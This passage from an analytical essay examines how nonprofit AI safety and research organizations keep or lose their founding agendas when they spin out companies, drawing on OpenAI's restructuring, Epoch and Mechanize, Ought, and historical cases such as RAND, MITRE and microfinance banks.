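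A minority stake gives a nonprofit little control over a company's research. After both rounds, the nonprofit in the example would still own more than the 2% needed to sue a PBC's directors over its public benefit, but it would have trouble winning. Real control requires special shares or the right to choose directors, and OpenAI's nonprofit has both.

### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger-scale research and deployment, and the nonprofit has controlled it since. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in the subsidiary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

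On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors put heavy pressure on the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a board and a company disagree over safety, but better evidence that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff and investors side with him.

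In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the company from the nonprofit. The company would run all of OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would own shares and have its own staff for what OpenAI called "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, questions whether the nonprofit would have kept the same mission. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital, that investors wanted conventional shares, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider those investors' interests.

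Jennings had begun her review that October, when news of the plan first came out. In May 2025, after talks with her and with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. This is the best argument for housing research in a charity. OpenAI's leaders were ready to give up the nonprofit's control, and the charity's legal status gave two outsiders enough power to make them reconsider.

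The new structure took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the new PBC. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, sets out most of the Foundation's powers:

| The Foundation's power | Its weak point |
|---|---|
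| It appoints all the company's directors and can remove them | At first, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also directors of the company |
| It can veto changes to the mission, a sale of the company, and new shares that carry votes for directors | Its own board can decide to give up the special shares that carry these rights |
| Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model | The committee has to overrule a decision that normally belongs to the chief executive |
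| It can use the company's research, technology and staff free of charge | It has to ask for them |

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and doesn't depend on its 26% stake. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire financial stake and still choose the company's board. Funding rounds can't dilute this power either. A small research nonprofit could ask for the same arrangement in a spin-out, though investors would probably want something in return.

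The right to free services is less well known and could be even more useful to a small research nonprofit. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the company can't end the agreement without the Foundation's consent. Similar terms would have let a nonprofit like Ought keep using its product's data and borrow the engineers it had lost, though somebody at the nonprofit would still have to plan the experiments.

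### The same people on both boards

In *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, former OpenAI employee Page Hedley argues that putting the same people on both boards weakens the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors, since most of the Foundation's directors would be dismissing themselves. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He noted that the nonprofit's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

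The boards overlap because OpenAI wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to train annually in their duties to each. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thought the settlement offered stronger protection than the earlier proposals, but said of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Training seems unlikely to change that. Directors who serve only on the Foundation's board are a better remedy, and the settlement required at least two within a year. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the first. ARC's Paul Christiano also serves only on the Foundation's board and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

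Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, gives a similar power to people outside the business. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees.

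These directors can dismiss a chief executive or stop a dangerous product. They are less likely to notice when a research team loses two people, which doesn't require their approval. A board seat protects a founding agenda only if the director knows the agenda, receives figures on its staff and budget, and is willing to argue about them.

### A stated purpose and the people who can enforce it

OpenAI's company has the same mission as the Foundation, and its charter is stricter than an ordinary public benefit corporation's. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Bracy objects that the charter doesn't define which decisions count as safety and security issues. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general treat every action and decision by the safety committee's members as one, so the committee can probably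 bring a disputed question under the rule by taking it up.

Several people can enforce the commitments, but each has limits. California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a significant cut in the Foundation's special rights. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal, and take disputes to court in San Francisco. The notice gives him time to sue, but not the power to veto the change. Bracy reports that the attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in response to a public records request. Her coalition of more than 50 organizations also asked the US securities regulator to pause or attach conditions to OpenAI's planned share sale until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks.

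Donors have a harder time enforcing a mission. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and later sued over its move towards profit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury found after two hours that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge accepted the verdict. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Such deadlines are a particular problem with mission drift, because a donor has little to complain of after the first small change but may be too late to sue by the time the change is obvious.

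### What happened to OpenAI's research?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is the obvious counterexample, but it was brief and apparently had little to do with the mission.

OpenAI's founding purpose was much broader than Ought's or ARC's, so it is harder to say whether it survived. Research on advanced AI has grown enormously inside the company. The evidence on safety research is mixed. The Decoder reports that in the months after Altman's return, leading researchers including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, warning that the company was putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded the team the two had led, which studied how to align AI systems more capable than people.

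OpenAI still publishes safety research, such as its comparison of process and outcome supervision, and almost certainly employs more safety researchers than it did as a small laboratory. But this part of its founding research probably makes up a smaller share of the organization now and has less influence over what the company does next.

The nonprofit has become mainly a grantmaker. In September 2025 Taylor described the first part of a $50 million programme for community groups working on AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity (Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). The Foundation's later priorities include disease research and reducing the harms of AI. These are reasonable ways to help humanity benefit from AI, but a laboratory's founders would probably not have considered them its research programme.

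None of the 28 clauses in the California memorandum requires OpenAI to do particular research, employ a minimum number of safety researchers, or reserve computing power for them. The attorneys general could reasonably leave such requirements out, because their job was to protect OpenAI's charitable mission, which does not name a research agenda. The Foundation's formal control lets it borrow the company's researchers or appoint directors who would spend more on safety research, but it could go years without doing either.

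Nobody knows what would have happened if the nonprofit had given up control in 2019. OpenAI might have grown even faster and spent less on safety. If investors had instead refused to accept the nonprofit's control, OpenAI might have stayed a small laboratory, leaving the nonprofit in charge of less.

### Luthien's unfilled seat

Luthien had more ordinary reasons to become a company. It cited the rules of its start-up programme, which ran from January to April 2026, and the speed of the market. Developers were quickly adopting AI coding agents, and Luthien wanted to ship products while its work could still influence how they did so. It was also still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible.

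Luthien said it had contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and dealt with each existing grant case by case. That is better than moving the money first and telling donors later. Handling grants individually also suits a small group, because one funder may be happy to support the same work in a company while another can give only to charities. But Luthien did not publish the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether any grant still had to be spent on the work it was meant for.

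Apollo Research, whose conversion Luthien used as a model, had told its funders as early as 2023 that it might become a company. Its old nonprofit was to keep supporting the wider field, but the details were not yet settled.

Luthien's charter allows an outside body to elect a director to look after the mission, much like the directors in Apollo's reserved board seats. Luthien put off the appointment, without setting a deadline, so that the structure could change as the company grew. Until someone fills the seat, that safeguard depends on the founders, who have signed pledges committing to the mission.

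Luthien's founders also have shares with seven votes each. If all the other shares have one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. In the earlier example, the nonprofit's 12.8% would carry 50.7% of the votes if its shares had the same rights, so extra votes can preserve control through two funding rounds. But Luthien's extra votes protect the founders' judgment. If the founders decide that the original research no longer matters, those votes will make it harder for anyone to stop them.

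### Mechanize, a company Epoch AI could not control

Epoch AI collects data on AI and forecasts its effects. In April 2025, three Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced Mechanize, a start-up whose purpose many of Epoch's supporters opposed. *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes a plan to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn whole jobs by trial and error, with the goal of making possible "the full automation of the economy". It puts the potential market at $60 trillion a year, the total pay of the world's workers. The start-up's investors included Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison, who had also backed Conjecture.

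Epoch had no announced shares in Mechanize, board seats or say over its purpose. The founders had left their jobs or were about to, and a former employer has little claim on what people know. California, where many AI groups are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining or starting a competitor. An employer can own software and data, and one critic asked whether Mechanize would pay to use Epoch's tests of AI ability. But Epoch could not have stopped its former staff from building new tests.

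Dyos reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor and said the company was the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Another critic took the announcement as almost confirming that Epoch's research had been contributing directly to work on more capable AI. This charge was more serious for Epoch because it concerned research that donors had already paid for, some of them presumably expecting it to make AI safer.

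The founders defended the goal of automating all labour, arguing that it could produce enormous economic growth, higher living standards and goods nobody can yet imagine. Besiroglu said that wages could rise in jobs that complement AI, and that even if they fell, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. This defence addresses the worry about unemployment, though not very well for people who own nothing, and it doesn't address Elmore's complaint that more capable agents would be dangerous.

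Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed at Epoch. He said that he had helped start it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more, and had tried to be open about this. He added that his staff held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him also used Epoch's work. This is a fair defence of the research, since a count of data centres is equally useful to people who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up. But his account also means that donors who gave to Epoch to support AI safety were relying on a purpose that many of its researchers did not share.

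Epoch's own agenda seems to have survived the departures. Epoch kept its director and was still attracting large grants more than a year later, though it lost some trust by losing control of the new company. Ought, by contrast, held shares in Elicit but had no research team left.

### Money tied to the research

Donors can protect research more directly by restricting their gifts, which binds the charity to the purpose in the grant agreement. An attorney general can enforce the restriction, but donors often can't sue over a completed gift unless the agreement gives them that right, so a foundation that cares about a research agenda should have the right written in. The foundation can also pay in yearly instalments and stop if the work stops, which is much cheaper than suing.

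A grant's wording affects how closely it ties an organization to its founding research. A grant "for AI safety" would cover nearly everything in these cases, including Elicit, METR and ControlAI, while a grant for experiments on whether people can supervise a more capable AI system step by step would have covered Ought's founding research and little else. The Future of Life Institute's general-support grant left Ought's directors free to spend the money on Elicit instead.

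Even a carefully worded gift may not add any research. Suppose a charity spends $1.2 million a year of unrestricted donations on a research team. A foundation then gives $400,000 that the charity may spend only on that team. The director can use the gift for a third of the team's costs and move $400,000 of the unrestricted money to a product. The charity has kept its promise, but the research budget is still $1.2 million. To prevent this, the agreement could set a minimum for the whole research budget or specify which new research posts the gift must fund.

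A restriction can also outlast the reason for it. If every researcher leaves, the charity has nobody to spend the money on and can't use it for anything else. The donor then has to release the money, take it back if the agreement allows, or wait while the charity recruits. To prepare for this, the donor and charity can agree in advance that the money can move with the researchers to another organization, which would protect the agenda even if the charity lost interest in it.

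A reserve set aside before a split pays salaries from the first day. Paying the same team for two years would cost $2.4 million. In the equity example, the parent could accept 17.6% of the company instead of 20% and take the $2.4 million difference in cash. The company's founders may resist because they want investors' money for the product, but the parent has the most bargaining power before the split.

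A board that only labels the money a research reserve can later vote to spend it on something else. A stronger arrangement puts the money in a separate trust, or with a foundation that releases it only for the salaries of people working on a named question. The beneficiaries should include whoever continues the work, in case the parent closes. A reserve won't stop researchers from leaving, and it runs out after two years. But it gives them time to publish a result, raise their own grants or find out that the idea doesn't work, and they don't have to wait for anyone to sell a share.

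## What does experience outside AI show?

AI safety organizations have been splitting for only a few years, too short a time to show whether a research agenda can last. Other fields have older cases, and researchers have measured the results of some of them. The most useful cases are two research institutes that gave up air-defence work in the 1950s, microfinance charities that became banks, and companies that developed a new product alongside an old one.

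### Two institutes that gave up air-defence work

The research institute RAND began in 1946 as a division of Douglas Aircraft that did research for the US Air Force. It had formal power over its agenda from the start. According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, RAND's agreement with the Air Force let it start its own projects and turn down requests that didn't suit its 200 researchers.

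In 1951 about six people in a RAND laboratory were working on how people and machines operate together. By 1956 their project had become a division of more than a thousand people, larger than the rest of RAND combined. The division trained air-defence crews and wrote programs for SAGE, the computer network the Air Force was building to direct the defence of US airspace. It became a separate nonprofit, the System Development Corporation (SDC), in November 1956 and began to operate independently in December 1957. According to MITRE, a company with similar origins, SDC had a $20 million contract to continue the work.

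System Development Corporation wrote in its company overview that RAND's trustees split off the division because they saw it had reached the edge of an important new technology that needed an independent organization. The division's size is a simpler reason. If RAND had kept a thousand people who worked mainly for one military command, it would have found its right to refuse Air Force requests much harder to use, because refusing could have meant dismissing half the staff.

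RAND remained a research institute. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a history from the professional society for operations research, describes how RAND began to develop systems analysis in its first decade, and credits RAND with major contributions to physics, political science, health and other fields. In 2019 it had six North American offices. But a programme this broad is much easier to continue than work on a single question like Ought's, because almost any good research counts towards it. RAND's early work on people and machines went to SDC, which became a for-profit company in 1968. The computer maker Burroughs bought SDC in 1980, according to SNAC's *System Development Corporation*.

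The second institute, Lincoln Laboratory, had a narrower purpose. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) established it in 1951 to develop an air-defence system, which became SAGE. As SAGE turned from an experiment into a working military network, people at MIT increasingly doubted that it belonged in a university. The Secretary of the Air Force, James Douglas, wanted a specialized group to take over the engineering, according to the IT History Society. A new nonprofit, MITRE, took on that role in July 1958, a month after the Air Force installed the first of 23 SAGE sites. Robert Everett left Lincoln to become MITRE's technical director, and 485 of his colleagues also moved there.

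Lincoln then moved into radar, space surveillance, satellite communications and solid-state electronics, according to *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The laboratory survived, but much of its founding task went to MITRE. This was a good result for MIT because the task had largely succeeded. SAGE worked well enough to install, and the remaining work was engineering. A safety group whose central question is still open would lose much more if the people working on it left.

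These two cases are weaker evidence than they look. They involved the same military customer and the same air-defence programme within two years of each other, so they are closer to one case than two. People also remember them because the organizations became important, and an institute that spun out its engineers and then faded would be harder to find. The detailed histories are mostly about the organizations that left. *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981) is a history of SDC by an employee who joined in 1958, and *The Early History of the MITRE Corporation* (Murphy, 1972) covers MITRE's origins and first five years.

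### PRODEM and its bank

Microfinance lenders make very small loans to poor people. Many began as charities, and their supporters have argued about mission drift since the Bolivian charity PRODEM created a commercial bank, BancoSol, in 1992.

PRODEM started lending in 1987 and grew quickly. By 1990, people there believed that donors' money was too inflexible for it to keep growing. A bank could borrow in the market and take deposits. *BANCOSOL* (Gonzalez-Vega, Schreiner and colleagues, 1996) reports that PRODEM handed over to the bank, BancoSol, $3.96 million in outstanding loans, about 14,300 clients, and some of the property from its urban branches. More branches followed. BancoSol also got experienced staff, a tested lending method, knowledge of which clients repaid, and most of PRODEM's leaders. PRODEM kept about a third of the bank's shares.

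This resembles Ought's sale of Elicit, where the leaders also left. Gonzalez-Vega and colleagues point out that BancoSol could have paid more for what it received. The price did not fully reflect the value of PRODEM's years of experiments, so the charity in effect subsidized the bank.

But PRODEM kept operating, specializing in rural lending, where it had its own borrowers and interest income. Like Lincoln Laboratory, it gave up much of its original activity and found another. It later expanded beyond rural lending. In 2000 it established its own regulated lender, which by 2002 had branches in medium-sized cities as well as the countryside, according to CAF's *Subordinated loan signed for Prodem Financial Fund* (2002). A later profile by MFTransparency lists 44,919 borrowers, 40–60% of them in urban areas.

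Meanwhile BancoSol grew much faster than PRODEM could have on donations. It had more than 60,000 active clients by late 1994. The average amount outstanding also rose, as one can calculate from Gonzalez-Vega and colleagues' figures for the transfer, a later note by CGAP, a microfinance research group, and Triodos Investment Management's *History of BancoSol*:

| Date | Loans outstanding | Number of borrowers or loans | Average |
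|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $3.96 million | 14,300 | $277 |
| November 1996 | $43.1 million | 69,900 | $617 |
| About 2016 | Over $1 billion | Over 250,000 | Roughly $4,000 |

Inflation and rising incomes in Bolivia explain some of this increase. Gonzalez-Vega and colleagues examined the early part of it and concluded that BancoSol had not drifted, but they were writing only four years after the bank opened. BancoSol started mainly with loans to groups, whose members typically guarantee each other's repayments because they have no collateral. By about 2016, 98% of its loans went to individuals.

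Commercial funding did not protect BancoSol from trouble. *Banco Solidario S.A* (Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri, 2016) reports that the bank's performance worsened in mid-2000 for internal and external reasons, and that a new chief executive had to lead a recovery.

### Measuring drift in microfinance

Researchers most often measure drift by average loan size, because poorer people usually borrow less. They also look at the share of borrowers who are women, the share in rural areas, and the share who borrow in groups.

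Average loan size can mislead about whom a lender serves. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* explains that lenders keep the first few loans small to limit their risk, even when clients could use more. If a lender gives each new client $100 and raises this to $300 once she has repaid, its average loan is $100 when all its clients are new and $200 when half are established, even though it serves the same kind of people.

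In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) used rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008. The average loan, adjusted for purchasing power, fell by 2.2% between 1999 and 2007. Average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled over roughly the same period, so on this measure lenders seemed to be reaching poorer people, if anything. The lenders did not shift towards individual loans or cities either. The share of lenders with a stated policy of favouring women fell by 35% between 2001 and 2007, which was the only sign of drift.

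Mersland and Strøm also tested what makes loans larger. A rise of one standard deviation in a lender's profit per client went with a rise of 0.54 standard deviations in its average loan. The same rise in operating cost per client went with a rise of 0.85, and the statistical evidence was stronger. This makes sense because a small loan takes nearly as much staff time as a large one, so an inefficient lender needs large loans to cover its costs. Mersland and Strøm concluded that people worried about drift should pay more attention to efficiency and less to commercialization.

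Mersland and Strøm's sample leaves out lenders that never sought a rating, and most of those that sought one wanted outside funding. More importantly, an industry average doesn't show what happened to the charities that became companies. They left that question for later work.

Mersland then helped to answer this question in *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016), which followed 66 charities for up to seven years before and after they became shareholder-owned firms. Their average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, with a sharp increase in the year of the change and the year after. This timing makes it unlikely that loans grew only because clients were slowly building up their businesses.

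Clients also benefited. Interest rates, measured by what the lenders earned on their loans, fell from 39.5% to 33.6%. D'Espallier and colleagues used each lender's earlier years to predict what it would have charged if it had stayed a charity, and attributed 3.9 points of the 5.9-point fall to becoming a company. The average number of depositors rose from about 8,000 to 53,000, and at least half the lenders stopped relying on donations or subsidized loans.

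D'Espallier and colleagues had no control group of charities that stayed charities. They also could not tell whether richer clients had replaced poorer ones or joined them, so they concluded only that they could not rule out drift.

*Stemming the Tide of Mission Drift*, Frank's study for Women's World Banking, a network that supports lending to women, tracked 27 lenders from 2002 to 2006 and compared them with a similar set of charities. Most of the 27 had become regulated companies. Women's share of these companies' borrowers fell from 88% two years before the change to 60% four years after it, while it rose slightly at the charities. The number of women borrowing from the new companies still rose, because they were growing so fast.

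Loan size, however, rose by about 12% at the transformed lenders, from $867 to $975, and by about 84% at the charities, from $303 to $557. Judged only by growth in loan size, the charities had drifted more. The two groups also differed from the start, since the transformed lenders' loans were nearly three times as large in 2002. Frank tested statistically whether the change of form had caused the differences, but the sample was too small for a clear answer.

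Other research on lenders that changed form mostly agrees that their loans get larger. D'Espallier and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons, by Chahine and Tannir and by Wagenaar, that found this. *Paradigm Shift of Microfinance Institutions in Nepal* (Sherpa, 2025) found that lenders that became for-profit gained clients and made larger loans. Sherpa interpreted this as mission drift, but we would expect the same result if the lenders kept their old clients and added richer ones.

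These findings are compatible with Mersland and Strøm's. Transformed lenders were only about 5% of the lenders in Wagenaar's data, so their loans could grow a lot without raising the industry average much. The best reading is that charities that became companies started making larger loans, often to a smaller proportion of women, but microfinance as a whole did not abandon the poor in those years.

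Microfinance offers better evidence about converting an organization than about spinning out a new one. More than 200 microfinance institutions have become banks since BancoSol, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, but usually the charity's lending business itself took a new legal form. PRODEM, the charity that created BancoSol, is unusual because it continued to lend alongside the bank.

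### Separate units under shared leaders

Companies face a related problem when they develop something new while still selling what they already make. O'Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovations by 15 business units in nine industries. They sorted the attempts by how the company had organized them:

| Design | Where the new project was | Attempts | Reported success rate |
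|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Inside the existing departments | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team | Inside the company but outside its usual hierarchy | 9 | 0% |
| Unsupported team | Outside both the organization and its hierarchy | 4 | 0% |
| Ambidextrous | In a separate unit whose head worked closely with the company's senior leaders | 15 | Over 90% |

O'Reilly and Tushman also found that the existing business nearly always held steady or improved under the ambidextrous design, and often declined under the others. Their explanation is that a separate unit can have its own staff and working habits, while shared leaders make sure it gets money and expertise from the rest of the company. When the new product was meant to replace an old one directly, ordinary departments did just as well.

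USA Today tried two of these designs. In 1995 its publisher, Tom Curley, asked Lorraine Cichowski to launch a website, and she ran it independently on a separate floor. The newspaper's other executives saw the site as a competitor and gave it little help. The site ran short of cash and lost staff. Cichowski wanted to spin it out completely, but Curley refused and replaced her in 2000. He kept the website separate but had its new head meet the newspaper's editor every day, and he paid executives for the growth of the whole business. Both the newspaper and the website then did well.

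It's hard to know which change helped, because Curley changed the website's leader, the bonuses and several other executives at about the same time as the structure. The same problem affects the study's best evidence, that seven of eight projects improved substantially after switching to the ambidextrous design. Comparing a project with its own past is better than comparing different companies, but leaders usually reorganize a project when it is doing badly, and some of those projects would have recovered anyway.

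The success rates have other problems. One success in seven would be 14% and two would be 29%, so the 25% must be rounded or include partial successes. Over 90% of 15 means at least 14 successes. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large gap between designs, but the way the researchers chose and judged the cases could. They looked for companies attempting both kinds of innovation at once, so the sample was not random. They counted a project as successful if it sold well or if the company applied what it had learned, and the second test leaves a lot to judgment. They had also been promoting ambidextrous organizations since the 1990s. Several projects came from the same business unit, so one excellent executive could account for more than one success.

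Cause and effect may also run the other way. Senior executives are more likely to give their time to a project that already looks promising, and a project that none of them believes in becomes an "unsupported team" almost by definition. Five years later, Raisch, Birkinshaw and colleagues, including Tushman, acknowledged in *Organizational Ambidexterity* (2009) that several fundamental issues in this research remained open.

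The study also provides little evidence about true spin-outs. Only four of the projects were isolated teams, and an isolated team inside a company has neither its own investors nor its own board. Binns and Tushman say that the separate unit they recommend is not a spin-out. So the study supports a middle course between mixing two activities and dividing the organization, but it doesn't show that dividing it fails.

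### How far this applies to safety research

All these parents had sources of money that most safety groups lack. The Air Force paid RAND and Lincoln Laboratory before and after their splits, PRODEM earned interest, and the companies had profits. When ARC separated from METR, its theorists still depended on donors who might stop giving. The older cases show that a parent can survive losing a large activity if somebody keeps paying for what remains, but they aren't evidence that a split will persuade anyone to pay.

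Success was also easier to see in these cases. People could check whether an air-defence site worked, whether borrowers repaid their loans and whether a contact lens sold. A theory of how to supervise a more capable AI system may have no comparable test for years, so a director has less to show a sceptical board when the product team asks for more staff. Even in microfinance, where every loan is recorded, researchers disagree about what larger loans mean. Mersland and Strøm suggested more direct measures, such as the share of clients below a poverty line or the average loan to new clients. Before starting anything new, a safety group could similarly record who is working on its founding question.

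Scale also matters. RAND still had hundreds of people after losing more than half, whereas Ought had about ten, and losing most of them ended its work. The people who left RAND were also mainly trainers and programmers, whom its other researchers could do without. On this point the comparison fits ARC fairly well but not Ought, whose researchers also built the product.

PRODEM lost most of its leaders and its original urban business, but unlike Ought, it had a specific job to do afterwards, with its own customers and income. Its experience also suggests that a charity spinning out a product should ask a price that reflects the years of experiments behind it, since the buyer benefits from them.

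O'Reilly and Tushman's success rates don't carry over to AI safety groups, but their design might. A safety group could keep its founding research and its new activity in separate teams under one director, as ARC did before METR left. In the companies, however, the established product made the money and the uncertain new project needed protection, whereas in a safety group the founding research is usually the uncertain part and the new activity attracts the money.

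In 1991 Glenn Bradley, the president of Ciba Vision, a contact-lens maker in the same study, started six projects to develop new products and manufacturing methods. To pay for them, he cancelled dozens of small research projects on conventional lenses and gave the whole central research budget to the new work. Sales more than tripled in ten years, and the conventional lenses stayed profitable. O'Reilly and Tushman count this as a success for both the old business and the new one, but most of the old research had ended.
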